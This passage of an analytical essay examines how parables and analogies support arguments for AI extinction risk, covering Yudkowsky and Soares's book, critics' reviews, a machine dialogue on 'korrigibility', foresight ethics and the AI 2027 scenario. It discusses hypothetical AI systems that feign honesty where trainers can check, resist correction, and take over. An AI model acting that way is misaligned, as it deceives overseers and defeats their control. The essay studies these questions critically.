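| Guerrero-Saade: it is science fiction | The details of the stories | Misses until he names a premise |
| Gefter: the GPT-4 anecdote is misleading | A story that an advocate offered as evidence | Lands |

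The criticisms that count against a premise all make disaster seem less likely, but none shows that it is impossible. They are a much bigger problem for an advocate who puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent than for one who says only that the risk deserves attention.

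## Where do parables and analogies do the work of an argument?

Pinker attacked the story and missed parts of the argument. Advocates can make the opposite mistake, telling a story so well that nobody notices which parts of the argument are missing. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar criticism in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the classic case, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made it, rested on fuzzy concepts and toy thought experiments. Part of the interview covered the "brain in a box", a scenario in which one system goes from unremarkable to overwhelming with little in between, and what would change if progress were smoother.

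Vague concepts and toy examples make each other more misleading. Grace complains, for example, that "goal-directed" covers very different things. Someone who first meets the word "goal" in a story about paperclips will probably picture a machine maximising a single score, and may then accept conclusions about "systems with goals" that hold only for machines of that kind. Müller and Cannon found the same problem with "intelligence".

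One reply in the discussion that followed was that the theses behind the classic arguments, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, hold as abstract claims, but that people applied them too directly to the real world. Newer arguments for AI risk still use both theses but add premises and evidence, which should make us more confident that the early theorists got the basics right.

The reply is fair to the theses, but it concedes most of what Garfinkel wanted. If the old arguments needed further premises, then something else convinced the people who accepted the conclusion before anyone supplied those premises, and the stories are an obvious candidate. It is also unclear whether the continuity should raise anyone's confidence in the conclusion. A conclusion that survives a change of premises may be robust, or its defenders may have looked for new premises because they already believed it.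 To tell which, one would have to ask whether someone starting from the new premises alone would have reached the same conclusion.

### A book that opens its chapters with parables

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, is the best place to look for stories that serve as arguments. The first part argues that AI is dangerous, the second tells how a fictional AI called Sable exterminates humanity, and the third proposes an international ban. Almost every chapter outside the Sable story opens with a parable.

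In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that the chapter with the main argument for misalignment has too much story and too little evidence. They counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but "effectively zero empirical research" on whether present training methods produce alien motives. Barnett, who made the earlier comparison of chimpanzees with golden retrievers, founded Mechanize with Erdil and Besiroglu to automate work. Their essay opens by noting that critics expect their work to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate, but anyone can check the word counts.

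To judge whether a story serves as an argument, we can compare it with the claim it is meant to support and ask what else is needed to support that claim. This is more useful than counting words, because a long story may still be only an illustration.

| Story in the book or its appendix | Claim it serves | What the claim needs besides the story |
|---|---|---|
| Gods compete through the species they sponsor, and the hominid-god wins | Intelligence can beat claws, armour and poison | Evidence that AI would gain power from intelligence as humans did |
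| Alien birds care about the stones in their nests | A capable mind can value something that seems pointless to us | Nothing, if the claim is only that this is possible |
| Aztecs await the Spanish without knowing that guns exist | A more advanced opponent may have weapons its victims can't imagine | Evidence that AI would get that far ahead and be willing to use them |
| A chatbot named Mink ends up with bizarre tastes | Training gives an AI goals that nobody intended | Evidence about how training shapes goals |
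| Dragons grow up slowly, then roast the people who enslaved them | Gradual progress wouldn't make superintelligence safer | A reason why lessons learned from weaker systems wouldn't carry over |

Scott Alexander quoted the gods' game at length in his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten. In the scene, set two million years ago, the hominid-god announces that he has nearly won. The scorpion-god points out that his creatures have no armour, claws or poison, and the whale-god adds that they don't even have the largest brains. The redwood-god doubts that an ape could ever get off the ground by thinking hard, because he can't see where in its metabolism the rocket fuel would come from. A bacteria-god says that brains haven't been much of an advantage in billions of years of play.

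A species can dominate the planet through what its members work out and build, without any bodily weapon. Removing the gods from the parable doesn't weaken this claim, because humans did come to dominate the planet this way. The parable illustrates the claim well and corrects the specific error of looking for a creature's power in its body.

The reader is also meant to conclude that AI will be to humans as humans are to scorpions, and the evidence offered is an analogy with the history of our species. Grace's objection applies here, because humans owe their dominance more to accumulated knowledge than to individual cleverness. We would need evidence about AI, not human history, to know whether AI systems could use that knowledge better than their human rivals.

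The bacteria-god's position is more reasonable than the parable makes it look. Two million years ago, the gods had seen large brains win nothing for billions of years. That was decent evidence against the hominids, and a prudent god might have bet with him. He looks foolish because we know how the game ended. The journalist James Ball noticed this pattern throughout the book in *The end is nigh*, his review in The Spectator. Ball (2025) calls the parables "Just So" stories and compares them to a school play about road safety. He observes that in story after story the sceptics scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before they die horribly.

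That casting is a kind of argument, since readers learn from it to take scoffing as a sign of error. Real cases can also support the opposite casting. Alexander mentions the fear of overpopulation, in which the alarmed side won the argument and governments forcibly sterilised millions of people to prevent a disaster that never came. He also mentions the weeks in which Covid-19 was still confined to China, when the press called worry about it "speculative", though the worry proved justified. Readers can't learn how often the alarmed character is right from a set of parables that contains only cases like the second.

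### Ice cream, peacocks and Mink

The comparison between AI training and human evolution carries much more of the book's weight. Alexander calls it the central metaphor. Unlike the gods, evolution is real, and the comparison goes as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants.
2. It didn't produce creatures who want descendants above everything. It produced creatures with a jumble of drives, such as hunger, lust and a love of status, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time.
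3. Once people gained the power to change their conditions, the drives and the descendants came apart. People eat ice cream, use contraception, enter celibate orders, or devote their lives to quantum gravity or fentanyl.
4. AI training also selects, over and over, for whatever scores well on some measure.
5. So a trained AI will probably have drives that scored well in training, and it will pursue something other than the measure once it has the power to.

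Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody could have predicted the particular result. Someone who knew only that evolution favours reproduction would not have foreseen ice cream or the peacock's enormous tail.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison with evolution to Mink, an AI whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, which they call a stupid toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat and express delight forever. In the next, it prefers synthetic companions, as some men prefer cartoon women, and kills the humans. In the third, certain strange strings of text satisfy its drive more strongly than any conversation, as opioids do for people, and it spends eternity receiving them. In the last, it prefers angry partners for no reason that anybody could have guessed. The first version is a story of a careless wish, because Mink pursues what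 its makers specified. Only the later versions show a goal that nobody specified, and only those need the comparison with evolution.

The comparison between evolution and AI training works when used as a counterexample. It refutes the claim that selecting hard enough for a result produces minds that want that result. Humans are a real exception, so the claim is false however evolution differs from AI training.

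Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. They write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. As with MIRI's lottery tickets, the odds of a good result depend on how training selects goals. Evolution is evidence about those odds only if it resembles AI training in whatever makes goals go astray.

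### The genome and the parameters

Barnett and colleagues deny the resemblance. They accept that evolution and gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, both adjust something step by step to do better on some measure, but they say the similarity more or less stops there. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Gradient descent calculates, for every parameter, which way to change it to reduce the network's error, and then moves all of them a little:

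$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one parameter, $L$ is the loss, a number that measures the error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Natural selection acts only on the genome, so it has no such access to a brain. The genome contains nothing that the animal learned during its life and far less information than the brain. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each carrying at most two bits, and a brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. That is at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Evolution could specify a way of learning and some crude drives, but the rest had to come from experience.

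Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Unpredictable quirks in the final network would be no surprise, but they would be little evidence about a network that developers train directly. They think a better comparison is the learning within one brain, which, like training a network, adjusts the connections that produce behaviour. Someone raised in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will almost certainly regard it as immoral too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for".

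The difference they describe is real, and it weakens the analogy. It doesn't settle the question, because fine control over the parameters is not the same as fine control over the goals. Gradient descent can change every number in the network, but it decides how to change them by looking only at what the network does on the training examples. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output on example $x$, and $y$ the output its trainers want, then

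$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Suppose that one network is honest and another is honest only where its trainers can check. If they give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same loss, and the training score can't separate them. Yudkowsky made this reply when he explained why he still writes on the subject: the space of motivations is large, and the training data underspecify which one the AI ends up with.

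Barnett and colleagues can answer that, among networks with equal scores, gradient descent finds the ones that are easy to reach from where it starts, and those could well be the straightforwardly honest ones. This is a good answer, but it needs evidence about which networks are easy to reach, and their example of lending doesn't supply it. The child in the example has a human brain with evolved social instincts, and those instincts may be why moral teaching works on children at all. An advocate would say that the same upbringing wouldn't have the same effect on a chimpanzee. The teaching worked imperfectly even on humans, since medieval merchants who accepted the ban on usury devised contracts to get around it.

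Clara Collier's review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), comes closer to what the critics need. Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, points out that developers train the most capable systems on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and that when these systems have gone wrong their motives haven't been very alien. Flattering chatbots, for example, keep users engaged, which is profitable. Perhaps human writing does for a network some of what inherited instincts do for a child. That is an empirical claim, and it doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution.

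### What the test makes of evolution

Without the comparison to evolution, Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that training rewards behaviour in a limited range of situations, that many different goals would produce that behaviour, and that some of those goals would lead to disaster in a system with far more power. But they need most of the goals that training could plausibly instil to be disastrous, and for that they rely on evolution, the only time a selection process has produced minds as general as ours. The comparison therefore serves as evidence in their book as well as illustration, though it is only a single case.

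The evolution analogy gives a different result when evolution is replaced with a similar process. If the replacement is childhood learning, as in Barnett and colleagues' version, the trained mind mostly accepts what its teachers taught. Dog breeding is a more awkward comparison for both sides. Breeders act on the genome, the same narrow channel that natural selection uses, and still get animals with fairly predictable temperaments, so the narrow channel can't fully explain why human goals strayed. AI developers, like breeders, can select directly for the behaviour they want, which favours the optimists. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no breed has ever become cleverer than its breeders or had a reason to hide its temperament from them.

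The evolution story is easy to retell with the opposite ending. There are about eight billion humans, most adults have or want children, and our DNA is far more abundant than it was when our ancestors were a few scattered bands. One reader of Yudkowsky's later work argued that if developers align AI as well as evolution aligned humans towards making particular DNA sequences abundant, then humanity wins in some strong sense. Pessimists answer that the story isn't over. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, and people with still more power over their circumstances might stop using DNA altogether. Both sides tell the same history but end it at different points. Evolution therefore supports the claim that goals can diverge from what selection favoured, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the result would be catastrophic.

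### Poisoned cookies and unfriendly dragons

Barnett and colleagues think the analogy reflects a worse problem, which is that no observation could count against the theory behind it. They argue that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is "just not very much evidence" about a system's internal state, because its makers trained it until it behaved that way.

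The critics reply with their own story. A colleague brings home-made cookies to the office. He could be generous, or he could be planning to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals involving cookies aren't generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible.

This analogy fails as evidence when one swaps a detail. Bayes' rule shows why. If $E$ is the friendly behaviour,

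$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid E)}{P(\text{good}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{bad})}{P(E\mid \text{good})}.$$

A competent poisoner would bring cookies just as cheerfully as a generous colleague, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the cookies barely change the odds. We trust the colleague because the odds were tiny to begin with, as we know from long experience that few office workers are murderers. The same friendliness would be weaker evidence of later behavior if it came from a stranger who knew he would get the job only if he seemed kind. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, and the two sides disagree about the starting odds.

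The critics are still partly right. The fraction is close to 1 only for a system that is good at pretending. A less capable system with hostile goals would slip up now and then, so a huge number of friendly conversations is evidence that today's ordinary chatbots are not secretly hostile. It is weaker evidence that a much more capable system trained in a similar way would not be.

Yudkowsky and Soares's dragon story is the clearest case in their book of a story that takes the place of an argument. They use it to answer people who expect AI to improve slowly. If you tried to enslave hostile dragons, they write, it wouldn't matter how fast the dragons grew, because the mature ones would "look at each other and nod and then roast you." Without the dragons, there is hardly any argument left. In the story, the dragons are hostile, nothing their keepers do as they grow changes this, and they act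 together. Each of those points is in dispute when it comes to AI.

Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we have no basis for knowing whether slow growth would make them safer. The objection is sound, but they then argue from people genetically engineered over many generations to be extremely intelligent, who don't exist either. They say such people would pass through intermediate stages, so we could notice problems and adjust. But these people would be human throughout, and an AI might not be. Barnett and colleagues also compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't conquer the world. Microsoft does exist, but it consists of people, so the comparison has the same weakness as Grace's argument about corporations.

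The critics' case is stronger when they discuss actual AI systems. They note that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand solution, because OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Advocates reply that humanity would get only one chance with a superintelligence, and that reply doesn't depend on the dragon analogy.

### Can an argument do without experiments?

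Defenders sometimes respond to demands for evidence by saying that a logical argument doesn't need prior experiments. Alexander makes a related complaint about sceptics who say no one should predict a catastrophe that has never happened, or warn of one without a precise mathematical model, but who worry about other things that also lack a precedent or a model.

He is right that such rules would prove too much, but Barnett and colleagues don't propose them. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence, and ask instead for a theory of training that makes testable predictions about existing systems. Logic alone can't supply that theory. It can show that a clever mind with a trivial goal involves no contradiction, but not what gradient descent does to a network trained on a large part of the internet, just as Norton's pure thought couldn't discover how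 fast cannon balls fall.

But the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is too strong. According to Collier, Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and it has spent plenty of time there. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly. They should conclude that the two men made some testable claims, that some of those failed, and that their confidence in extinction barely changed.

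Collier argues this, and calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In one chapter, the reason to expect strange goals is that developers grow modern AI systems by training and don't craft them by hand. But Yudkowsky also expected strange goals in 2006, when he assumed programmers would craft AI by hand. At the time, he thought an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself.

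She has swapped a detail, though she doesn't call it that, and found that the conclusion doesn't change. This result can be read in two ways. The way developers build AI may never have mattered, because the danger comes from superintelligence itself. In that case the chapter on growing AI is an illustration, and the conclusion needs support from elsewhere. Or the way developers build AI matters as evidence, in which case a change as large as the one from hand-written programs to neural networks trained on human writing should have raised or lowered the estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares can take either reading, but they can't use the chapter to persuade readers on the second and then switch to the first when somebody points out that most chatbots are well-behaved.

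The reviewers have very different outlooks, but all found the same gap in the book's argument. Collier belongs to the same rationalist movement as Yudkowsky, Alexander puts the chance of disaster below 25 per cent and recommends the book to ordinary readers, and James Ball thought it dreadful. Ball says it doesn't explain how we would get to such an advanced AI, why safeguards would have to fail or why the AI would necessarily kill us. Alexander wonders whether misalignment, the book's main focus, is the step most people doubt, and he complains that the Sable story depends on an invented technique that lets one AI leap ahead. Collier found two sentences in the introduction on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go abruptly from below human ability to far above it.

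Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. He is right that if any system ever becomes able to defeat humanity, there will be a first one, whether it arrives suddenly or after decades, and that nobody can fully rehearse that moment. But the book also has to explain why failure at that moment is nearly certain. Most of what engineers learned from years of studying earlier systems may still apply if the new one closely resembles them, but little will if it is far more advanced. The claim of near certainty therefore depends on a large difference between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, and none of the parables gives a reason to expect that difference.

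### Klurl, Trapaucius and the fleshlings

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *On Fleshling Safety* (2025), a dialogue of about 23,000 words that he asked readers to treat as nonfiction with a fictional frame. Its characters are two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius. Trapaucius started life on Earth long ago by leaving a simple replicator there, and on his last visit, 20,000 years earlier, he found creatures with bows and arrows. Reasoning much like the redwood-god, he is sure that these "fleshlings" can't be dangerous because they can't multiply 64-bit numbers and their metabolism couldn't turn a centrifuge fast enough to enrich uranium.

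He is also sure they will be "korrigible", meaning that they will let their creator correct their goals, as a well-made machine child would. He expects them to hand over their precious metals when he explains who he is. Klurl says that evolution could have given them many other motives for listening to their parents, perhaps some odd mixture of "love", "imitation" and "respect", and that these might not lead them to obey a robot demanding iridium. When the two arrive, they find that humans have thousands of nuclear weapons, and a woman they abduct for questioning deceives them.

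The dialogue contains an argument that works without any robots. Trapaucius keeps naming pressures that would favour korrigibility, and Klurl agrees that the pressures exist but asks how strong they are. Suppose that they favour korrigibility by ten to one over any single alternative, and that there are a thousand alternatives. Its probability is then

$$\frac{10}{10 + 1000} \approx 1\%.$$

If there were only ten alternatives to korrigibility, each with odds of a trillion to one against it, korrigibility would be nearly certain. This example is clearer than anything the reviewers quote from the book. It shows that neither side can win by pointing out that training isn't random, as optimists do, or that there are many possible goals, as pessimists do. Both sides need numbers, and the dialogue has none for training real AI systems. One reader praised the wording and asked for a justification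 "grounded in reality".

Readers disagreed mainly about Klurl's luck. He rushes to the planet worried about nuclear weapons and finds them. He offers love and respect as arbitrary examples of alien motives, and humans turn out to have both. One reader complained that nothing in Klurl's reasoning singled out these outcomes, so the author was "cheating evidence into play". The reader parodied the story with two characters waiting for a random number generator's output. One worries that it will be 8,888,888,888 and demolishes the other's silly reasons for thinking it won't. That number does come up, but the worry was still unreasonable, even though the arguments against it were bad.

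Another reader defended Yudkowsky's story, saying that Klurl mostly argues that Trapaucius is too confident, and that his examples are real so that readers can be sure they are possible. Invented examples would have been fictional evidence. The defender thought a story's fairness depends on how typical its outcome is. A story in which somebody prays and then wins the lottery is misleading because most people who pray don't win, but a story in which somebody takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fine. On this view, anyone who finds Yudkowsky's ending unfair is disagreeing about how the world works, not about how to use stories.

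The defender is right about the lesson that Trapaucius should not have ruled things out. That lesson would survive if the machines arrived to find the fleshlings still hunting with bows, because he would still have had no good reason for his certainty. But Klurl also acts. He buys expensive shields and hurries across the galaxy, and the author presents him throughout as the sensible one. The objector is right that the story doesn't show this much caution was proportionate. To learn that, readers would need to know how often creatures with bows have nuclear weapons 20,000 years later, and the story gives them one case, which the author chose and every reader already knows to be true.

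Another reader thought the deeper fault was Trapaucius himself, because he doesn't make the argument of people who think that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, accepts correction fairly well. They claim that Anthropic's training steered the model toward following instructions, a pattern already common in the human writing it had learned from, and that this carries over to new situations well enough to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity is inexact too, and it was good enough for landing on the Moon. They don't claim that every mind would naturally accept correction. They may be mistaken about Claude, but Klurl never has to answer their argument.

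Yudkowsky said he had written for people who still think that training an AI gives it a reason to have the motives its trainers want. Another comment pointed out that he could be accused of similar reasoning, if he thinks that training an AI on long tasks gives it a reason to develop the coherent, single-minded motives he fears. If the data leave the AI's goals as open as he says, they may also leave open whether it has long-term goals at all. MIRI answers that nobody can do long and difficult work without steering towards distant outcomes. The fleshling story doesn't help readers judge that claim about what such work requires.

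## What do foresight and technology ethics ask of claims about the future?

A new technology is easiest to change while it is still in the laboratory, but at that stage nobody knows what effects it will have. Two fields try to help people make decisions despite this uncertainty. Foresight is the organised study of possible futures, often through sets of scenarios. Anticipatory technology ethics is the branch of ethics that assesses technologies before they exist or come into wide use. The debate over which claims about the future deserve attention developed around nanotechnology, medical devices and plans to enhance human beings, so its participants worked out most of their standards without taking a position on the paperclip maximizer.

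### When "if" turns into "when"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) criticizes ethicists who debated immortality and mind-reading machines. He argues that they start from a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. His clearest example concerns ageing. If we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. It doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, but he thinks enthusiasts move from the first claim to the second.

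The slide amounts to leaving out a factor. If a harm $H$ can happen only when a technology $T$ arrives, then

$$P(H) = P(T)\times P(H\mid T).$$

Suppose the technology has a 5 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 60 per cent chance of doing the harm. The chance that it arrives and does the harm is 3 per cent. Somebody who forgets the "if" will report 60 per cent, which is the chance of the harm assuming the technology arrives.

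Trend lines make it easy to forget the "if" in a forecast. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes suggested that with "a similar rate of progress" they might match natural speech by 2020, but didn't specify whether the speed would keep multiplying or keep rising by the same amount. If it multiplied by twenty every four years, patients would pass ordinary speech (roughly 6,000 bits a minute, counting letters the same way) by about 2013. If it rose by the same number of bits each year, they would reach only about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or about four words. The data fit both readings. Nordmann's more basic objection was that spelling by concentrating may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts,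 so there may be no trend to extend.

He contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

One of Nordmann's examples is a 2006 argument by Bostrom about AI. Bostrom wrote that to assume machine intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, "seems at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption", and that it was therefore important to consider that it might arrive within fifty years. Nordmann read this as inferring from uncertainty that both outcomes are equally likely, and compared it to creationists who want equal treatment because biologists lack absolute proof. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom's conclusion, which was only that the possibility deserves consideration. It is fairer to his reasoning, since doubt that machine intelligence is thousands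 of years away is not evidence that it will arrive within fifty. Nordmann's description of human-level AI as something that "remains incredible" has held up less well, now that several large companies are trying to build it.

He also worried that ethicists who discussed thought-controlled machines were wasting their limited time and neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which already relieved tremors and severe depression when switched on and had disturbing effects on mood. Gebru makes a similar complaint about talk of extinction.

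Defenders of speculation replied that a ban on it would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. They also denied that ethicists should attend only to whatever is most likely. A sufficiently bad outcome can justify preparation even when it is improbable, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies. If preparing costs $C$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the chance $p$ of a loss $L$, it is worthwhile when

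$$p\,r\,L > C.$$

If the loss is 10,000 times the cost of preparing, and preparing halves its chance, then any $p$ above 0.02 per cent is enough.

In principle, the calculation answers the charge of waste, because an improbable outcome can still be important. It doesn't justify moving from "if" to "when", because that move leaves out the probability $p$. For remote technologies, nobody can tell a chance of 0.02 per cent from one a hundred times smaller, so the calculation favours whoever imagines the largest loss. Speculation can be defended against Nordmann's attack, but its defenders still need some way of estimating chances.

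### Engineers know the technology, but who knows its uses?

Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, offered a method for getting evidence. He accepts that speculation about future technology is often badly wrong, and also that ethicists who wait for certainty will have nothing to say until it is too late to help. His *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012) divides the subject into three levels.

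The technology level covers a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Some ethical problems are visible at this level before anybody has built anything. It was clear early on, for example, that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste whatever the reactors looked like. The artifact level covers the devices and procedures that people make with those techniques, which in the nuclear case include bombs, reactors, smoke detectors and the irradiation of food. Nobody could have derived that list from the physics. The application level covers particular uses by particular people, where the problems can be quite local. A drug may be dangerous only for patients who also take another drug, and the builders of a power plant may wrong its neighbours by ignoring their complaints about noise.

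Brey asks for different evidence as claims become more specific. For claims about the technology itself, he thinks ethicists should consult engineers and will probably need nobody else. For claims about artifacts and applications, he thinks they need forecasts. They should start with existing studies, then survey or convene experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing people as well as engineers. They can also take ideas from science fiction if someone then checks whether those ideas are feasible. Ideally, a study would end with dated predictions for each field of use, but Brey admits that limited time and money will usually prevent this.

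Brey is wary of assuming that combining many forecasts produces a better one. The European ETICA method gathered projections from government papers, academic articles and company visions, on the theory that their separate biases would tend to cancel out. He objects that many of those texts didn't use any forecasting method, and that someone should assess each prediction before including it. Biases cancel only if they are independent, and people who write about the future influence one another by reading each other's work.

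The levels help sort claims about AI, which are often mixed together. "Training can produce goals that nobody chose" is about the technology. "Companies will sell systems that run long projects unsupervised" is about artifacts. "A stationery company will tell one to make as many paperclips as possible" is about an application, and if that forecast is wrong, it has no bearing on the claim about training.

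For AI, though, Brey's advice on the first level is the least satisfactory, because he assumes that engineers can describe the present and future state of their technology. Engineers who agree about how to train a network disagree sharply about what the training does to its goals. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether anyone could control the result. An ethicist who consulted only one of them would get a confident answer that depended on which one she asked.

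### Three claims inside a promise

Engineers also need money, which is another reason not to take them at their word. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) point out that promises about new technologies often serve to attract support and usually turn out false or incomplete. Nordmann and a colleague, Arie Rip, had asked ethicists to begin with "reality checks" on such promises. Lucivero and colleagues agree with the aim but think the phrase makes the job sound too easy. Nobody can check a claim about the future against reality in advance, but ethicists can ask what a promise assumes and which audiences would find it plausible once they looked closely.

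Lucivero and colleagues test this on a chip for measuring male fertility, under development at a Dutch university. According to the press coverage, men could test themselves privately at home, the diagnosis would be more reliable, and insurers might save money. They find three claims in this coverage: that the device will work, that people will use it as intended, and that its use would be good.

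To judge whether a promised technology will work, some technology ethicists ask who is speaking, to whom, and what the speaker hopes to gain. They also recommend visiting the laboratory, where researchers are franker about what remains uncertain. One chip, for example, registers a change in electrical resistance as each cell passes between two electrodes. Its developers thought it too inaccurate to replace the decisive laboratory tests or to give an adequate result from one measurement. Readers of the news would hardly have guessed this. A speaker's interests are a reason to check the claim, and the same applies to the people whom Andreessen accuses of being paid to worry about AI.

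For the second claim, the ethicist writes out the intended use in detail, including how a man gets the chip, how many times he must repeat the test, and what the gynaecologist does when he brings it in. Doctors, nurses and patients can then identify the steps that wouldn't happen. They may also think of uses the designers hadn't, such as checking a bull's fertility before a sale.

The claim that the device would be a good thing assumes that people will go on wanting what they want now. Lucivero and colleagues criticize predictions about values for making this assumption, though they find predictions about machines too speculative. Technologies have changed what people value before. The contraceptive pill, for example, separated sex from procreation, and so weakened one of the main grounds on which people condemned homosexuality. Values may also conflict today, since engineers may care most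 about the chip's accuracy, doctors about control of the results, and patients about being able to carry it home.

A promise that passes all these checks is more plausible to more people, but not necessarily more likely to come true. Describing the use in detail can even widen the gap between how plausible the promise seems and how likely it is, as extra detail does in any story. The method is better at finding steps that fail than at estimating the probability of those that survive. It is still valuable, because a forecaster who has to explain to somebody who runs a power station how an AI system would get its electricity will discover assumptions hidden in a general statement about "resources".

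### What is the imagined future for?

How strict these checks should be depends on the speaker's purpose. Philosophers often use impossible cases, and Nordmann accepts this. He says they take such scenarios "seriously enough to generate insights from them" but not seriously enough to believe them. He would even welcome public discussion of immortality as a way for people to find out what they value. He objects when someone presents such scenarios as foresight.

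Sven Ove Hansson helped devise an early method for assessing the ethics of new technologies. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, he accepts speculative examples in basic moral philosophy to the extent that moral principles are supposed to hold in extreme circumstances, though he says this supposition itself needs a defence. In applied ethics, which aims to guide decisions about actual patients or devices, he finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify and sometimes harmful.

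Some accounts of speculation are more positive. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculative thinking can bring out values people would otherwise neglect, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions nobody would otherwise have asked. Speculation can have these benefits even if the imagined future never comes, so they are not evidence that it will.

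Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, takes a position between Nordmann and the defenders of speculation. Grunwald thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, as long as someone first clarifies what kind of knowledge it rests on. He calls the result explorative philosophy and denies that it is ever applied ethics.

Grunwald also distinguishes three ways a picture of the future can guide people. When forecasts of a subject largely agree, decision-makers can treat them as a prediction and look for the best policy on that basis. When the forecasts differ moderately, they are more useful as a set of scenarios, and a sensible policy does tolerably well in all of them. When they diverge completely, they can't guide policy in either way, but they are still evidence about the people who made them. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* quotes his remark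 that "the divergence of futures reflects the plurality of the present". It also includes his advice to take a future apart and look for its assumptions, including what it holds constant and what its makers simply "set" without any basis in knowledge.

Forecasts of advanced AI look like the last kind, with MIRI's leaders and Andreessen at opposite ends. Under Grunwald's approach, we would ask what each side assumes about technology, companies and governments today. This is useful for understanding why they disagree, but it is also a retreat from judging which forecast is closer to the truth, and somebody has to decide now whether to regulate the laboratories.

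### Five standards, and a scenario that can fail them

These writers disagree about how much speculation to allow, but their advice overlaps enough to yield a short list of standards for anyone who makes a claim about the future:

1. **State the assumptions.** Include whatever the claim holds constant, and mark the figures that are guesses.
2. **Make each step plausible.** Ask people who know that step, and remember that the builders of a device may know little about its users.
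3. **Consider several alternatives.** They should differ in something that matters to the outcome.
4. **Keep the "if".** A consequence of a technology is only as likely as the technology allows.
5. **Declare the purpose.** A prediction has to be probable, while a scenario for exploring choices only has to be possible and instructive.

The purpose comes last in the list, but it determines how to apply the rest. A planner checking whether a hospital could cope with a flood doesn't have to show how likely a flood is, but an insurer setting premiums does.

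*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a good case to try the list on. It tells month by month how a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027 and ends up with systems far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do well on assumptions, because they published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and other inputs, which critics have attacked step by step. They also said that their purpose was to be as accurate as they could, not to recommend a course of action. They do less well on alternatives. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everybody and one in which people keep control of it, but both branch off late in the same story and so share its fast timetable. The title makes it easy to forget that the scenario is conditional, since some of them thought a later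 date more likely than 2027. Putting dates on events did, however, let them check their work. Early in 2026 they graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, with most of the others roughly on schedule. At that rate, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, or the middle of 2029. The rate may change, since the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. The grades also cover only the early part of the story, which extended trends that could already be measured, and the later events, including the AI takeover, could not yet be graded.

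## Do foresight standards apply to an abstract argument about goals?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors could grade *AI 2027* because they had put dates on events. The structural argument consists of five premises and a conclusion, with no dates, companies or plot. People still judge it as a scenario, asking whether it sounds plausible or why it leaves out happier versions. Only some of the standards for scenarios apply to a claim of the form "if people build such systems, disaster could follow".

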